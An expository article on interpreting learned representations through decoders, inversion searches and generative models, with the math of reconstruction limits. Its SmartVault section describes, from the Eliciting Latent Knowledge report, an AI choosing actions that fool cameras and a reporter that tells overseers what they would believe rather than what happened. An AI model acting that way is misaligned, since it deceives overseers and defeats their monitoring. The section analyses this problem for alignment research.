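# Interpreting learned representations through reconstructed and generated outputs

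## Encoders, decoders and the idea of looking at outputs

A neural network that processes images turns each one into a list of numbers that people cannot read. Researchers can study such a list by turning it back into a picture and looking at the result. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, did this with a NASA photograph of the Earth. They fed the photograph to ResNet-50, a standard image network, and kept the 2,048 numbers that it computed near its end. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, consists of 150,528 numbers, over seventy times as many. A second network, trained on the ImageNet photo collection to draw pictures from such lists, then produced pictures of 256 by 256 pixels using only the 2,048 numbers and random noise. For ordinary ImageNet photographs, the pictures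 were very close to the originals and even preserved the pose and size of animals.

### The basic terms

An encoder is a network, or part of one, that turns an input into a representation. In this example, the encoder is ResNet-50. The representation is the numbers the encoder produces, often a single list (a vector) but sometimes a grid. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder that turns a 224-by-224 picture into a 14-by-14 grid with 768 numbers in each cell. That is 150,528 numbers, as many as in the input, so this encoder does not shorten its input, though it may still lose some of the content. In language models, a representation is usually called an activation, meaning the numbers at one layer and one position in the text.

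The decoder is the network that produces the image, and a reconstruction is its approximation of the original input. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a decoder on the last layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The decoder takes that layer's 1,000 numbers and returns a picture of 128 by 128 pixels. Its reconstructions are blurry, but they get the colours and the rough placement of large objects right.

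Encoders usually give the same representation to many different inputs, and all the inputs that share a representation make up its preimage. For example, an encoder that only turns colour photographs grey gives the same output for red, green and blue apples of the same brightness, so the preimage of that grey apple contains all three. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) show five visibly different pictures that an AlexNet-type classifier maps to practically the same 1,000 numbers.

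The image a decoder returns from the preimage depends on its prior, that is, on what it assumes about likely images before it receives the representation. A prior learned from photographs would rule out the blue apple but not the red or green one. Dosovitskiy and Brox in effect tested this when they computed simple image features from grey versions of photographs and trained a decoder to return the colour originals. Although the features contained no colour information, the decoder often gave sky, sea, grass and trees their correct colours. It left some areas grey, including people, and occasionally produced a wrong colour. Such filled-in detail comes from the prior, not the representation. Almost any output mixes detail from both, and separating them requires an argument about probabilities.

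### Four kinds of generator

An autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder that learn together. Bank, Koenigstein and Giryes (2020), in *Autoencoders*, write the task as a search for the encoder $A$ and decoder $B$ that achieve

$$\min_{A,B}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\Delta(x, B(A(x)))]$$

where $x$ is an input, $\Delta$ measures how far the reconstruction is from it, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over the data. Nothing in the formula stops the two networks from simply copying the input, so designers usually make the representation smaller than the input. This narrow point is the bottleneck. It guarantees less than one might hope. Even with a bottleneck of one number, a large enough encoder could give every training image a serial number, and the decoder could memorise which image belongs to which.

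The variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), can also make new images. Its encoder gives a mean and a spread for each coordinate instead of one fixed value, and the decoder works from a random draw $z$ within that range. In the common case where all the distributions are bell-shaped, training minimises

$$c\,\|x - f(z)\|^2 + D_{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(g(x),h(x))\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

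Here $f$ is the decoder, $g(x)$ and $h(x)$ are the mean and spread from the encoder, and $c$ is a weight. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the encoder when its ranges differ from a single standard bell curve. After training, decoding a random $z$ drawn from that curve produces an image that was not in the data. Kingma and Welling call the curve the prior, but it is a prior over representations, not over images like the one described earlier.

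Generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014, have no encoder. A generator turns random numbers into images while a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish those images from real photographs. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The images tend to be sharp because the discriminator can use blur to identify generated ones. Researchers use the generator as a decoder by giving it the representation as an additional input.

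A diffusion model is trained to remove varying amounts of random noise from photographs. To make an image, it starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. Bordes and colleagues used a diffusion model for the Earth pictures and fed the 2,048 numbers into the network at every step. The starting noise differs from run to run, so one representation yields many pictures. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related method called flow matching. Its network learns which way to move along a straight line from a random starting point $z_0$ to an image $z_1$, with intermediate points $z_t = (1-t)z_0 + t z_1$.

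### Three ways to train an encoder

The information an encoder keeps depends a good deal on what its training rewards. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) sort image encoders by whether their training signal comes from human labels, accompanying text, or the images alone.

A network trained with labels learns to name the category of a photograph. AlexNet learned from ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, which are sorted into 1,000 categories. Such training does not reward a network for keeping information that doesn't help it identify the category. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) object that a label often reduces a rich picture to a single concept from a fixed list.

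Captions are a looser kind of label. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and used them to train CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text. At each step, the encoders process $N$ images and their $N$ captions. Training makes each image's representation more similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of the other captions. Only $N$ of the $N^2$ possible pairings count as correct. Radford and colleagues set $N$ to 32,768, which gives over a billion pairings per step.

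SigLIP, a later model of the same type, is trained to decide separately for each image-text pair whether the text belongs to the image. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, kept that task and added others. Their encoder is also trained with a small text decoder that writes captions and locates the objects they mention. For the last fifth of training, the encoder also learns to match representations of partial and masked views. SigLIP and SigLIP 2 share an architecture, so Allakhverdov and colleagues could compare them to study what the additional tasks change. The comparison is imperfect because SigLIP 2 was trained on text in many languages, while SigLIP was trained only on English text.

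Self-supervised training uses images without labels. In DINO, the method of Caron and colleagues, two networks of the same design receive different crops of one photograph. The "teacher" gets only large crops, typically more than half of the picture, while the "student" also gets small ones and learns to match the teacher's output. The student's output for a crop of a paw and some grass therefore has to be much the same as the teacher's output for the whole dog. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. In every method of this sort, the networks could agree perfectly by returning the same numbers for all images. DINO prevents this collapse by rescaling the teacher's outputs. Caron and colleagues put a linear probe, a simple classifier, on top of the 2,048 numbers from a DINO-trained ResNet-50, and it named the right ImageNet category for 75.3% of photographs, close to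 the 79.3% for a ResNet-50 trained with labels.

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) hides parts of an image and learns to predict the representation of the hidden parts from the visible rest. Older methods predict the missing pixels. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) argues that predicting representations lets the encoder drop unnecessary pixel-level detail. Like CLIP, DINO and ordinary classifiers, an encoder trained this way has no decoder that produces images, so anyone who wants to view its representations has to add a way to turn them into images. Perera and colleagues used the same inversion method to obtain detailed images from five encoders, two trained with labels, two with captions and one by self-supervision.

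### Four questions about a representation

Researchers look at outputs to answer different questions, and the same picture can be good evidence for one and poor evidence for another.

Bordes and colleagues study what a representation retains and discards by generating many images from a single representation. They count whatever stays the same across the images as retained and whatever varies greatly as discarded. The evidence that something was discarded is weaker, because a poor decoder may fail to use information that the representation contains.

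Decoder outputs can show how a representation is organised, including whether a property sits in a few coordinates or is spread over all of them. Allakhverdov and colleagues swapped red and blue in a set of photographs and looked for a matching operation on the encoder's output. They found a single linear map, applied identically at every position of the grid, that made the decoder produce pictures with the two colours swapped. Bordes and colleagues took the representation of a dog wearing clothes and set to zero the coordinates it most often shared with similar images. The decoder then produced images of various clothes without the dog.

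Outputs are less direct evidence of what a network uses than of what information its layers contain. Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered colour from AlexNet's upper layers, which shows that the colour information was still there, but not that AlexNet needs it to tell a dog from a cat. The decoder is a separate network and can use numbers that the classifier's later layers do not use. To find out what the classifier uses, a researcher has to change something and see whether the classifier's answer changes.

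### Ways to obtain an output

The most direct route needs no trained decoder. Mahendran and Vedaldi start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the encoder returns nearly the representation they are after. They minimise

$$\|\Phi(x) - \Phi_0\|^2 + \lambda R(x)$$

where $\Phi$ is the encoder, $\Phi_0$ the target representation, and $R$ a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, on pictures that lack the smoothness of photographs. $R$ is thus a prior written by hand. The search begins afresh for every image and took about 6 seconds each on a graphics processor.

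Training a decoder on a frozen encoder shifts computation from reconstruction to training. Once trained, Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder needed about 5 milliseconds per image. The same method works for world models, networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a world model for robots that predicts representations. Its developers trained a decoder on robot videos so that they could view those predictions as frames.

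Some models, such as autoencoders, already have a decoder, so a researcher can change one coordinate of the representation step by step and view the decoded results. This is called a latent traversal. Researchers can also edit a representation using a decoder added later, as in the colour swap. A third method produces a counterfactual image, which is an input altered as little as possible to change a classifier's answer. Because this method tests the classifier's own output, it comes closer than the other two to showing what information the classifier uses.

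The output can also be text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a natural language autoencoder, in which one language model describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from the description.

### A short history

The practice is older than modern deep networks. Researchers had earlier rebuilt much of a photograph from hand-designed image features such as HOG and SIFT, which record the directions of edges in small regions. Others had experimented with inverting neural networks, but Mahendran and Vedaldi in 2014 were the first to invert the deep convolutional networks that had just come to dominate computer vision. Dosovitskiy and Brox followed in 2015 with trained decoders and added adversarial training in 2016. After that, as Perera and colleagues recount,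 the main interest moved from interpretation to privacy. A camera may send a server its encoder's output instead of the picture, and inversion shows how much of the picture can be recovered from that output. Work on interpretation continued with decoders that return many images, including the diffusion model of Bordes and colleagues in 2021. In the 2020s researchers also applied the approach to language models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports on its use with the company's Claude models, including in safety tests before release, and warns that the explanations sometimes contain details that were never in the text.

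## What an output can and cannot prove about a representation

Call the encoder $f$ and the representation of an input $z = f(x)$. A decoder receives only $z$. The most it can work out from $z$ is which inputs would have produced it and how likely each of them is, and the distribution $p(x|z)$ contains exactly that. For an encoder without randomness,

$$p(x|z) = \frac{p(x)}{\sum_{x':\,f(x')=z} p(x')} \quad \text{if } f(x)=z, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

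The encoder determines which images belong to a representation's preimage, and the data determine the weight of each image in it, so even a perfect decoder's output depends on both the encoder and the data.

### Averages and samples

Suppose training penalises the squared error between output and original. Fix one $z$, and let $m$ be the average of $x$ under $p(x|z)$. For any output $g$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|x-g\|^2 \,\big|\, z\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\|x-m\|^2 \,\big|\, z\big] + \|m-g\|^2 .$$

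The decoder cannot change the first term on the right, so its best output is $g = m$, the average of all the images compatible with $z$. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, point out that an average of valid images is often not a valid image. If a dog's ear could be up or down, the average has two faint ears. They demonstrate this with noisy pictures of handwritten digits. Every digit in their collection is pure black and white, but the estimate with the lowest squared error is a blurry grey.

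A generative decoder instead returns one draw $\hat{x}$ from $p(x|z)$. If the decoder is good, the draw is an image that could have occurred in the data, so it looks real. It is nevertheless further from the original on average. Given $z$, the original and the draw are two independent picks from the same distribution, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|x-m\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}-m\|^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\|x-m\|^2 .$$

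The sample has twice the squared error of the average, $m$, because its own deviation from $m$ adds to the original's deviation from $m$. A factor of two is 3 decibels in PSNR, the logarithmic scale engineers use for squared error.

The flow-matching model of Perera and colleagues returns roughly the average after one evaluation of its network and a sample after 20. For representations from ConvNeXt, an image classifier, the samples were less accurate than the averages (a PSNR of 20.78 against 21.87) but looked far more like photographs. Their FID, a statistical distance between a set of outputs and a set of real images, was 4.19, against 50.75 for the averages. The loss of accuracy is only about 1 decibel here, but the factor of two need not hold exactly because the model averages in the compressed space of an autoencoder and not over pixels.

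Blau and Michaeli prove that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. They measure realism by how well the best possible observer could tell a decoder's outputs from real images. Once a decoder is as accurate as its level of realism permits, it can improve on one only by giving up some of the other. This holds for every measure of accuracy, including those that compare images by the features a network computes from them. For squared error, Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the exact curve:

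$$D(P) = D^* + \big(\max\{0,\, P^*-P\}\big)^2$$

$D^*$ is the error of the average, $P$ is a distance between the distribution of outputs and that of real images, and $P^*$ is this distance for the average. At perfect realism ($P = 0$), the lowest possible error is at most $2D^*$ and usually less. Sampling is therefore realistic, but other realistic methods are often more accurate.

Realism alone is not evidence about a representation. Blau and Michaeli note that a program could ignore its input, return random photographs and still score perfectly for realism. Returning the most probable image does not solve the problem either. In their digit experiment, about one picture in eleven was blank. As they added noise, the most probable estimate was blank increasingly often, because all the blank pictures are identical while each handwritten digit is slightly different.

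Blur in a reconstruction can indicate lost information, but it can also hide information that the representation kept. In *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, Nash, Kushman and Williams (2018) trained classifiers on handwritten digits that had been randomly shifted, rotated and stretched. One classifier used global pooling, which keeps only the strongest response to each pattern across the image and so discards the pattern's position. A decoder trained on squared error produced very blurry digits for this network, as if the network had lost nearly everything. Samples from an autoregressive model, however, showed digits in varying positions with the style and orientation of the original. The network had lost the digit's position but kept information about its strokes, which the decoder blurred by averaging over possible positions.

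### What a good reconstruction proves

The usual measure of how much $z$ retains is the mutual information $I(x;z) = H(x) - H(x|z)$. Here $H(x)$ is the uncertainty about the input before seeing $z$ and $H(x|z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute it directly for photographs, because $p(x|z)$ is unknown. A decoder supplies a substitute, $q(x|z)$, which is the probability it gives to each image after receiving $z$. The two are related by

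$$I(x;z) = H(x) + \mathbb{E}[\log q(x|z)] + \mathbb{E}_z\big[D_{KL}\big(p(x|z)\,\|\,q(x|z)\big)\big].$$

The last term measures how far the decoder's distribution is from the true one. It is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound:

$$I(x;z) \ge H(x) + \mathbb{E}[\log q(x|z)]$$

*Variational Information Maximization for Feature Selection* (2016) credits this bound to Barber and Agakov, and Nash and colleagues applied it to the layers of image classifiers. The bound also applies to decoders that return a single image. If we treat that image as the centre of a bell curve with the same width in every direction, $\log q$ is the negative squared error, up to a scale factor and an added constant, so a smaller error gives a higher bound.

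Any decoder, however poor, gives a valid lower bound on the information in a representation. If it can reproduce the number plate of a car that was not in its training images, the representation must contain information about that plate. The test images have to be new because a decoder may have memorised its training images.

A poor reconstruction doesn't prove that the representation lost information. When $\mathbb{E}[\log q]$ is low, the information may be missing, or the decoder may have failed to extract it. For example, an encoder that encrypted every image would keep all of the content, but a decoder without the key would return little more than an average photograph. One way to prove a loss is to find two different inputs with the same representation. Whatever distinguishes them is missing from $z$, so no decoder could restore it. Mahendran and Vedaldi came close to such a proof when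 they found five pictures with nearly the same AlexNet outputs. Their result falls short only because even a tiny difference between outputs can carry information.

Comparisons between layers are a little easier, since $H(x)$ is the same for all of them and cancels. Nash and colleagues inverted four layers of classifiers for digits, house numbers and small colour photographs. The bound generally fell from layer to layer, with by far the largest drop between the first two. But the biggest visible change came between the second layer, whose samples still had the right objects, colours and positions, and the third, whose samples varied much more. They suggest that people underestimate how much information is in fine pixel detail. So texture that viewers wouldn't notice was missing can account for most of the bits, and counting bits doesn't replace looking at the pictures.

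The same study estimates that the digit classifier lost about 4.5 nats (6.5 bits) of information through global pooling, enough to pick out one of about 90 positions. This estimate is the difference between two lower bounds, so it is not itself a bound. If one decoder learned its task better than the other, part of the 4.5 nats comes from that difference and not from pooling.

### The constant-versus-varying rule

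The diffusion study of Bordes and colleagues popularised the rule that a representation encodes whatever stays constant across its samples and not what varies.

Researchers soon routinely treated features shared across decoded samples as present in the representation, and features that varied as absent. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* applies this rule to predicted representations of hidden image regions. The samples agreed on the pose of a bird's back or the top of a car and differed in fine detail and background, so the paper concludes that the predictor discards that information. But the decoder received only the average of the predictor's outputs over all positions, so the averaging may have removed some of it.

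A small example shows how the rule can fail even with a perfect decoder. Let each input consist of three numbers $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 0.9, and $x_3$ is independent of both. The encoder keeps only $x_1$, so $z = x_1$. Given $z$, $x_2$ follows a bell curve with mean $0.9\,x_1$ and variance $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, which is a standard deviation of about 0.44.

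| Number | Relation to $z$ | Standard deviation of samples | Squared error of the average | Squared error of a sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | identical | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | correlation 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| $x_3$ | independent | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The rule is correct for $x_1$ and $x_3$ but not for $x_2$. The encoder does not use $x_2$, so the decoder predicts it only from $x_1$, using their correlation in the data. The samples of $x_2$ therefore vary less than half as much as $x_2$ does in the data, and a researcher applying the rule would conclude that the representation mostly encodes $x_2$.

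The representation $z$ does contain information about $x_2$ in the statistical sense. The mutual information between them is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1/0.19)$, or about 1.2 bits. (Between $z$ and the whole input it is infinite, since $z$ contains a continuous number exactly. Nash and colleagues avoid this by working with pixels, which take a limited number of values.) But those 1.2 bits don't mean that the decoder recovers the $x_2$ of a particular input. For the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = -1$, the decoder returns an $x_2$ near 0.9, which is more than four standard deviations from the true value.

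Ordinary test data will hardly ever reveal the problem. Among inputs with $x_1 = 1$, fewer than one in 100,000 have an $x_2$ of $-1$ or below. A researcher has to construct inputs that break the correlation. If the test set draws $x_1$ and $x_2$ independently, the squared error for $x_2$ rises from 0.19 to 1.81 when the decoder outputs the average, and from 0.38 to 2 when it outputs a sample. Both are worse than the error of 1 from always answering 0. An encoder that kept both $x_1$ and $x_2$ would still allow perfect reconstruction, so the constructed data clearly distinguish two encoders that look rather similar on ordinary data.

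For photographs, the equivalent is a lawn painted purple or an elephant in a living room. If the decoder reconstructs the purple lawn as green, it filled in the green. Experiments have separately tested whether people notice such errors on their own.

Failing the test does not prove that the representation contains nothing about $x_2$. Suppose the encoder also keeps a faint trace of $x_2$, namely its value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. For $x_1 = 1$ and a noisy reading of $-1$, the correct average is

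$$\frac{0.9/0.19 - 1}{1/0.19 + 1} \approx 0.60 .$$

The output is still positive because the correlation outweighs the weak reading, even though the decoder has made no mistake. Comparing two inputs that differ only in $x_2$ helps show whether the representation retains any information about $x_2$. It retains some if the outputs change systematically, here from 0.90 towards 0.60, and none if the two representations are identical.

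Decoders can also break the rule by varying too little. Freirich and colleagues show that the most accurate realistic output can be a fixed function of $z$. In the example, a decoder could copy $x_1$ into the place of $x_2$. Across the data, its values of $x_2$ follow the correct bell curve, so they look perfectly realistic when judged on $x_2$ alone. Its squared error is $1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.9 = 0.20$, hardly worse than the average and about half that of a sample. But it always returns the same $x_2$ for a given $z$, so by the rule, $x_2$ would count as fully encoded. Adversarially trained generators also tend to vary too little. Nash and colleagues compared their samples with those of an earlier adversarial model, whose designers had added a term to its training to stop it from returning one fixed image. The adversarial samples still varied much less.

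A common safeguard is to run the generated images through the encoder again and compare the result with the original representation. Nash and colleagues did this with their classifier for small colour photographs. At the third layer, the average distance from the original representation was 0.74 for a random sample and 0.53 for the most similar training image, so many samples did not belong to the preimage. The check can catch bad decoders, but it can't detect details that the decoder filled in. In the example, every sample contains the correct $x_1$ and therefore produces exactly the original $z$, whatever value the decoder filled in for $x_2$.

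### Recoverable information and information the network uses

A decoder may also recover information that is really present but doesn't affect what the network does. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example. The correct label $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model computes two scores, $S = (0,\, Z-2)$, and chooses the class with the higher score. The score for class 1 is either $-2$ or $-1$, so the model always chooses class 0 and is wrong half the time. But a decoder can recover the correct label from the second score without error.

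*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count objects. These networks keep a separate vector, or token, for each region of the image. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the tokens that cover the objects, but replacing those tokens with activations from another run, a method called patching, did not affect the network's answer. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. Recovering information at some point in a network is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for showing that the network uses it there. Patching, in turn, doesn't prove that a token contains the count, since the token can change the answer by passing on an intermediate signal.

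Whether information counts as recoverable also depends on the decoder. *Use and usability* (2026), a review of how several sciences use the word "representation", objects to the habit of applying a linear decoder to every system, because different systems may store information in different formats.

The remedy is still to intervene on the representation, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends. The paper notes that the same caution applies to brains, where researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) adds, from earlier work, that the edit should remove the property completely and leave unrelated information unchanged.

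The three-number example shows why the second condition is hard to meet. Suppose a later layer outputs 1 when $z$ is positive. Changing $x_2$ in the input with $x_1$ held fixed has no effect on that output. Yet a decoder recovers 81% of the variance of $x_2$ from $z$, and editing $z$ changes both the decoded $x_2$ and the layer's output. These results don't establish that the layer uses $x_2$, because any edit to $z$ changes $x_1$ as well.

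### The SmartVault argument

In these examples, the output suggested more than the representation contained. An output can also look harmless while the network represents something alarming that the output cannot show. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with a thought experiment in which an AI operates the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. The argument has five premises.

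1. A trained predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow.
2. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to understand, so people judge them by watching the predicted footage.
3. A search procedure goes through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage people would approve of.
4. Some sequences lead to good footage and a missing diamond, for instance by replacing it with a fake or tampering with the camera. Nothing in the search rules these out.
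5. The predictor forecasts the footage correctly in these cases too. To do so, it must represent somewhere that the camera no longer shows the real room.

A predicted image can be accurate, sharp and reassuring even though the model's internal state contains a fact that would change a viewer's conclusion. This can happen even when the decoder works correctly, because many internal states lead to the same image. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates this with two worlds that have identical camera footage, one in which a diamond is safe and one in which a thief has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond.

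Christiano and colleagues imagine asking the model directly through a "reporter", a second output trained to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can supply training answers only for cases they understand. A reporter that translates the predictor's internal state would get those cases right, but so would one that predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage, so training on them can't distinguish the two reporters. This is the same problem as in the three-number example, with the footage as $x_1$ and the diamond as $x_2$, because in the cases people understand, the footage matches what happened to the diamond.

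One idea for the Alignment Research Center's prize competition was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. The center's counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a scenario consistent with the footage. Its answers would vary and sound plausible without describing what happened, much like filled-in detail in an image.

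In the report, Christiano and colleagues answer several objections to the thought experiment. One is that more cameras and more careful viewers would help. They agree that this is sensible but don't want to depend on it, because a capable enough system could find plans that fool all the sensors at once. Another is that a developer could refuse to build systems that choose incomprehensible plans. They reply that if such systems work well, someone will have a strong incentive to build one.

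A more technical objection is that *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* models the predictor as a Bayes net, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities, while real networks are messier. The paper accepts this but sees no reason why messiness would make an honest reporter easier to train. It seeks a method that works even in the worst case, because one that relies on people outsmarting the system could fail quickly as systems improve. This justifies looking for a better method, but it doesn't show how often real models would behave like the SmartVault.

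The argument depends most on the fifth premise, which is also the easiest to doubt. A predictor might have learned that certain actions precede pictures of a diamond without representing tampering. Christiano and colleagues infer that knowledge from the accuracy of the forecast, and they limit their claim to clear cases, in which the model correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event and can also predict how people talk about such events. The inference is stronger for a new and complicated plan than for one that resembles the training data. Even then, the model might use concepts that don't correspond to "diamond" or "camera". Christiano and colleagues regard this mismatch as a central unsolved part of the problem.

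The remaining remedy, from the three-number example, is to break the correlation on purpose. A trusted person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera and then label what really happened. Christiano and colleagues consider this and find that it covers only tricks that people can devise. A reporter that checked the footage and actions for every such trick would pass all the tests but still miss an attack that exploited a property of transistors that no one knows about.

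## Searching for an image that produces the same representation

To find different images with nearly the same representation, a researcher can search for them with the encoder itself, without training a decoder.

### How the search works

The search usually starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels over hundreds or thousands of steps, while the encoder's weights stay fixed. At each step, a program computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the distance to the target representation, and changes every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces it. With $\Phi$ again for the encoder and $\Phi_0$ for the target, each step follows the negative of the gradient

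$$\nabla_x \|\Phi(x)-\Phi_0\|^2 = 2\,J(x)^\top\big(\Phi(x)-\Phi_0\big)$$

where $J(x)$ is a table of how strongly each number in the representation responds to each pixel.

Suppose an encoder takes two pixels and returns their average, and the target is 100. If the pixels start at 20 and 80, the search raises both by the same amount and stops at 70 and 130. If they start at 200 and 0, the search changes nothing because the average is already 100. The difference between the two pixels therefore comes entirely from their starting values. Real encoders are more complex and leave far more of the image undetermined. The AlexNet-type classifier that Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted turns 154,587 pixel values into 1,000 numbers, so at any image there are at least 153,587 independent ways to change the pixels that, to a first approximation, leave the representation the same.

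When several images produce the same representation, a penalty on unnatural images determines which one the search returns. In the two-pixel example, even a small penalty on the difference between the pixels makes the search end at 100 and 100 from any starting point. This result looks tidier, but it is wrong if the original pixels were 70 and 130.

Mahendran and Vedaldi combined two penalties. Apart from a scaling constant, they minimised

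$$\frac{\|\Phi(x)-\Phi_0\|^2}{\|\Phi_0\|^2} + \lambda_1 \sum_{k} |x_k|^6 + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j}\big[(x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\big]$$

where $x$ is the image minus its average value. The first penalty keeps pixel values within a normal range, and the second makes neighbouring pixels similar. When they used the plain size of the differences instead of the square, isolated spikes appeared in the images. Squaring removed the spikes but washed out the edges.

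### What the first inversions of a deep network showed

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted the representations at all 20 processing steps of the classifier for 100 photographs outside its training data. They measured the remaining distance between the reconstruction's representation and the target as a percentage of the average distance between the representations of two different photographs. At the settings they chose, it was mostly below 20%, and it was 8.5% at the last layer.

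Inversions of the first few layers were almost exact copies. Inversions of the later convolutional layers, which still keep a grid of positions, looked like increasingly fuzzy photographs. The last layers mix information from the whole image, and their inversions contained parts similar to those in the original but arranged differently. The inversions of a flamingo photograph, for example, showed several flamingos or pieces of them, at various positions and sizes. Even an abstract pattern that fits none of the classifier's categories left recognisable traces in the last layer.

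The search can also match only some of the numbers in a layer. The early layers of this classifier have two separate groups of channels. Inverting one group gave blurred colour, and inverting the other gave fine differences in brightness, although nobody had designed the network to separate colour from brightness.

The comparison between layers is flawed because Mahendran and Vedaldi made the smoothness penalty ten times stronger for the middle layers and a hundred times stronger for the deepest, choosing its strength partly by eye. Some of the growing fuzziness must therefore come from the penalty. With the weakest penalty, the error at the last layer fell from 8.5% to 5.3%, but the images barely resembled photographs. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the deepest layers capture just a sketch of the objects, though a more careful conclusion is that a sketch is enough to come close to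 the same representation.

### From no prior to a diffusion model

Researchers have since replaced the handwritten penalty with neural networks. In the deep image prior, which Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky proposed in 2017, the search adjusts the weights of an untrained convolutional network that turns fixed random noise into an image. The network applies the same filters everywhere and blends neighbouring values, so it produces smooth shapes and repeated textures more easily than unrelated pixels.

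Guided diffusion uses a prior learned from photographs. At each step $t$, a diffusion model predicts the noise $\epsilon$ in its current noisy image $z_t$, which gives a rough estimate of the finished image:

$$\hat{z}_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

Here $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is how much of the original signal remains at step $t$. The program runs the encoder on this estimate, measures the distance to the target representation, and uses the gradient to adjust the next denoising step. The same diffusion model works for any encoder without extra training.

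*Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) applies both of these methods, and a search without a prior, to the same targets. The paper is mainly about reconstructing what a person saw from electrical brain recordings (EEG). The targets included the representations of four photographs in several image encoders and predictions of those representations from one person's EEG.

| Prior | What the search adjusts | Source of the prior | Steps |
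|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pixels | None | 2,500 |
| Deep image prior | Weights of an untrained network | The network's design | 3,000 |
| Guided diffusion | Each denoising step | ImageNet photographs | 1,000 |

Stronger priors could make the images more plausible, but they could also change an object's identity, pose or position. The images also differed between encoders under the same prior. With the deep image prior, Li and colleagues saw mainly object parts for a CLIP model, colour and texture for two other encoders, and contours for DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder. We can therefore learn more about the encoders from these differences than from a single image.

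The comparison is only a set of examples. Li and colleagues picked the four photographs from eight candidates because a different encoder gave good-looking inversions for them. The distance measure and the cropping changed along with the prior, and the diffusion runs included a smoothness penalty.

In *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, Shirahama, Yanobu and colleagues (2025) used guided diffusion with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to invert three encoders for 15 photographs, three times each. For CLIP, the squared distance between the generated image's representation and the target was between 0.02 and 0.15. By comparison, pairs of the 15 photographs were 6.77 apart on average, and two similar photographs of elephants were 1.40 apart.

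For ResNet-50, Shirahama and colleagues compared their search with the diffusion decoder of Bordes and colleagues, which takes the representation as input but doesn't compare its output's representation with the target. Most images from the search had representations less than 10 from the target, while most from the decoder were more than 100 away. All 45 images from the search were within 200, a rough limit for similar images, but only 22 of the 45 from the decoder were. So realistic images from the decoder often lie outside the preimage. The comparison somewhat favours the search, because it minimises the same distance used for scoring.

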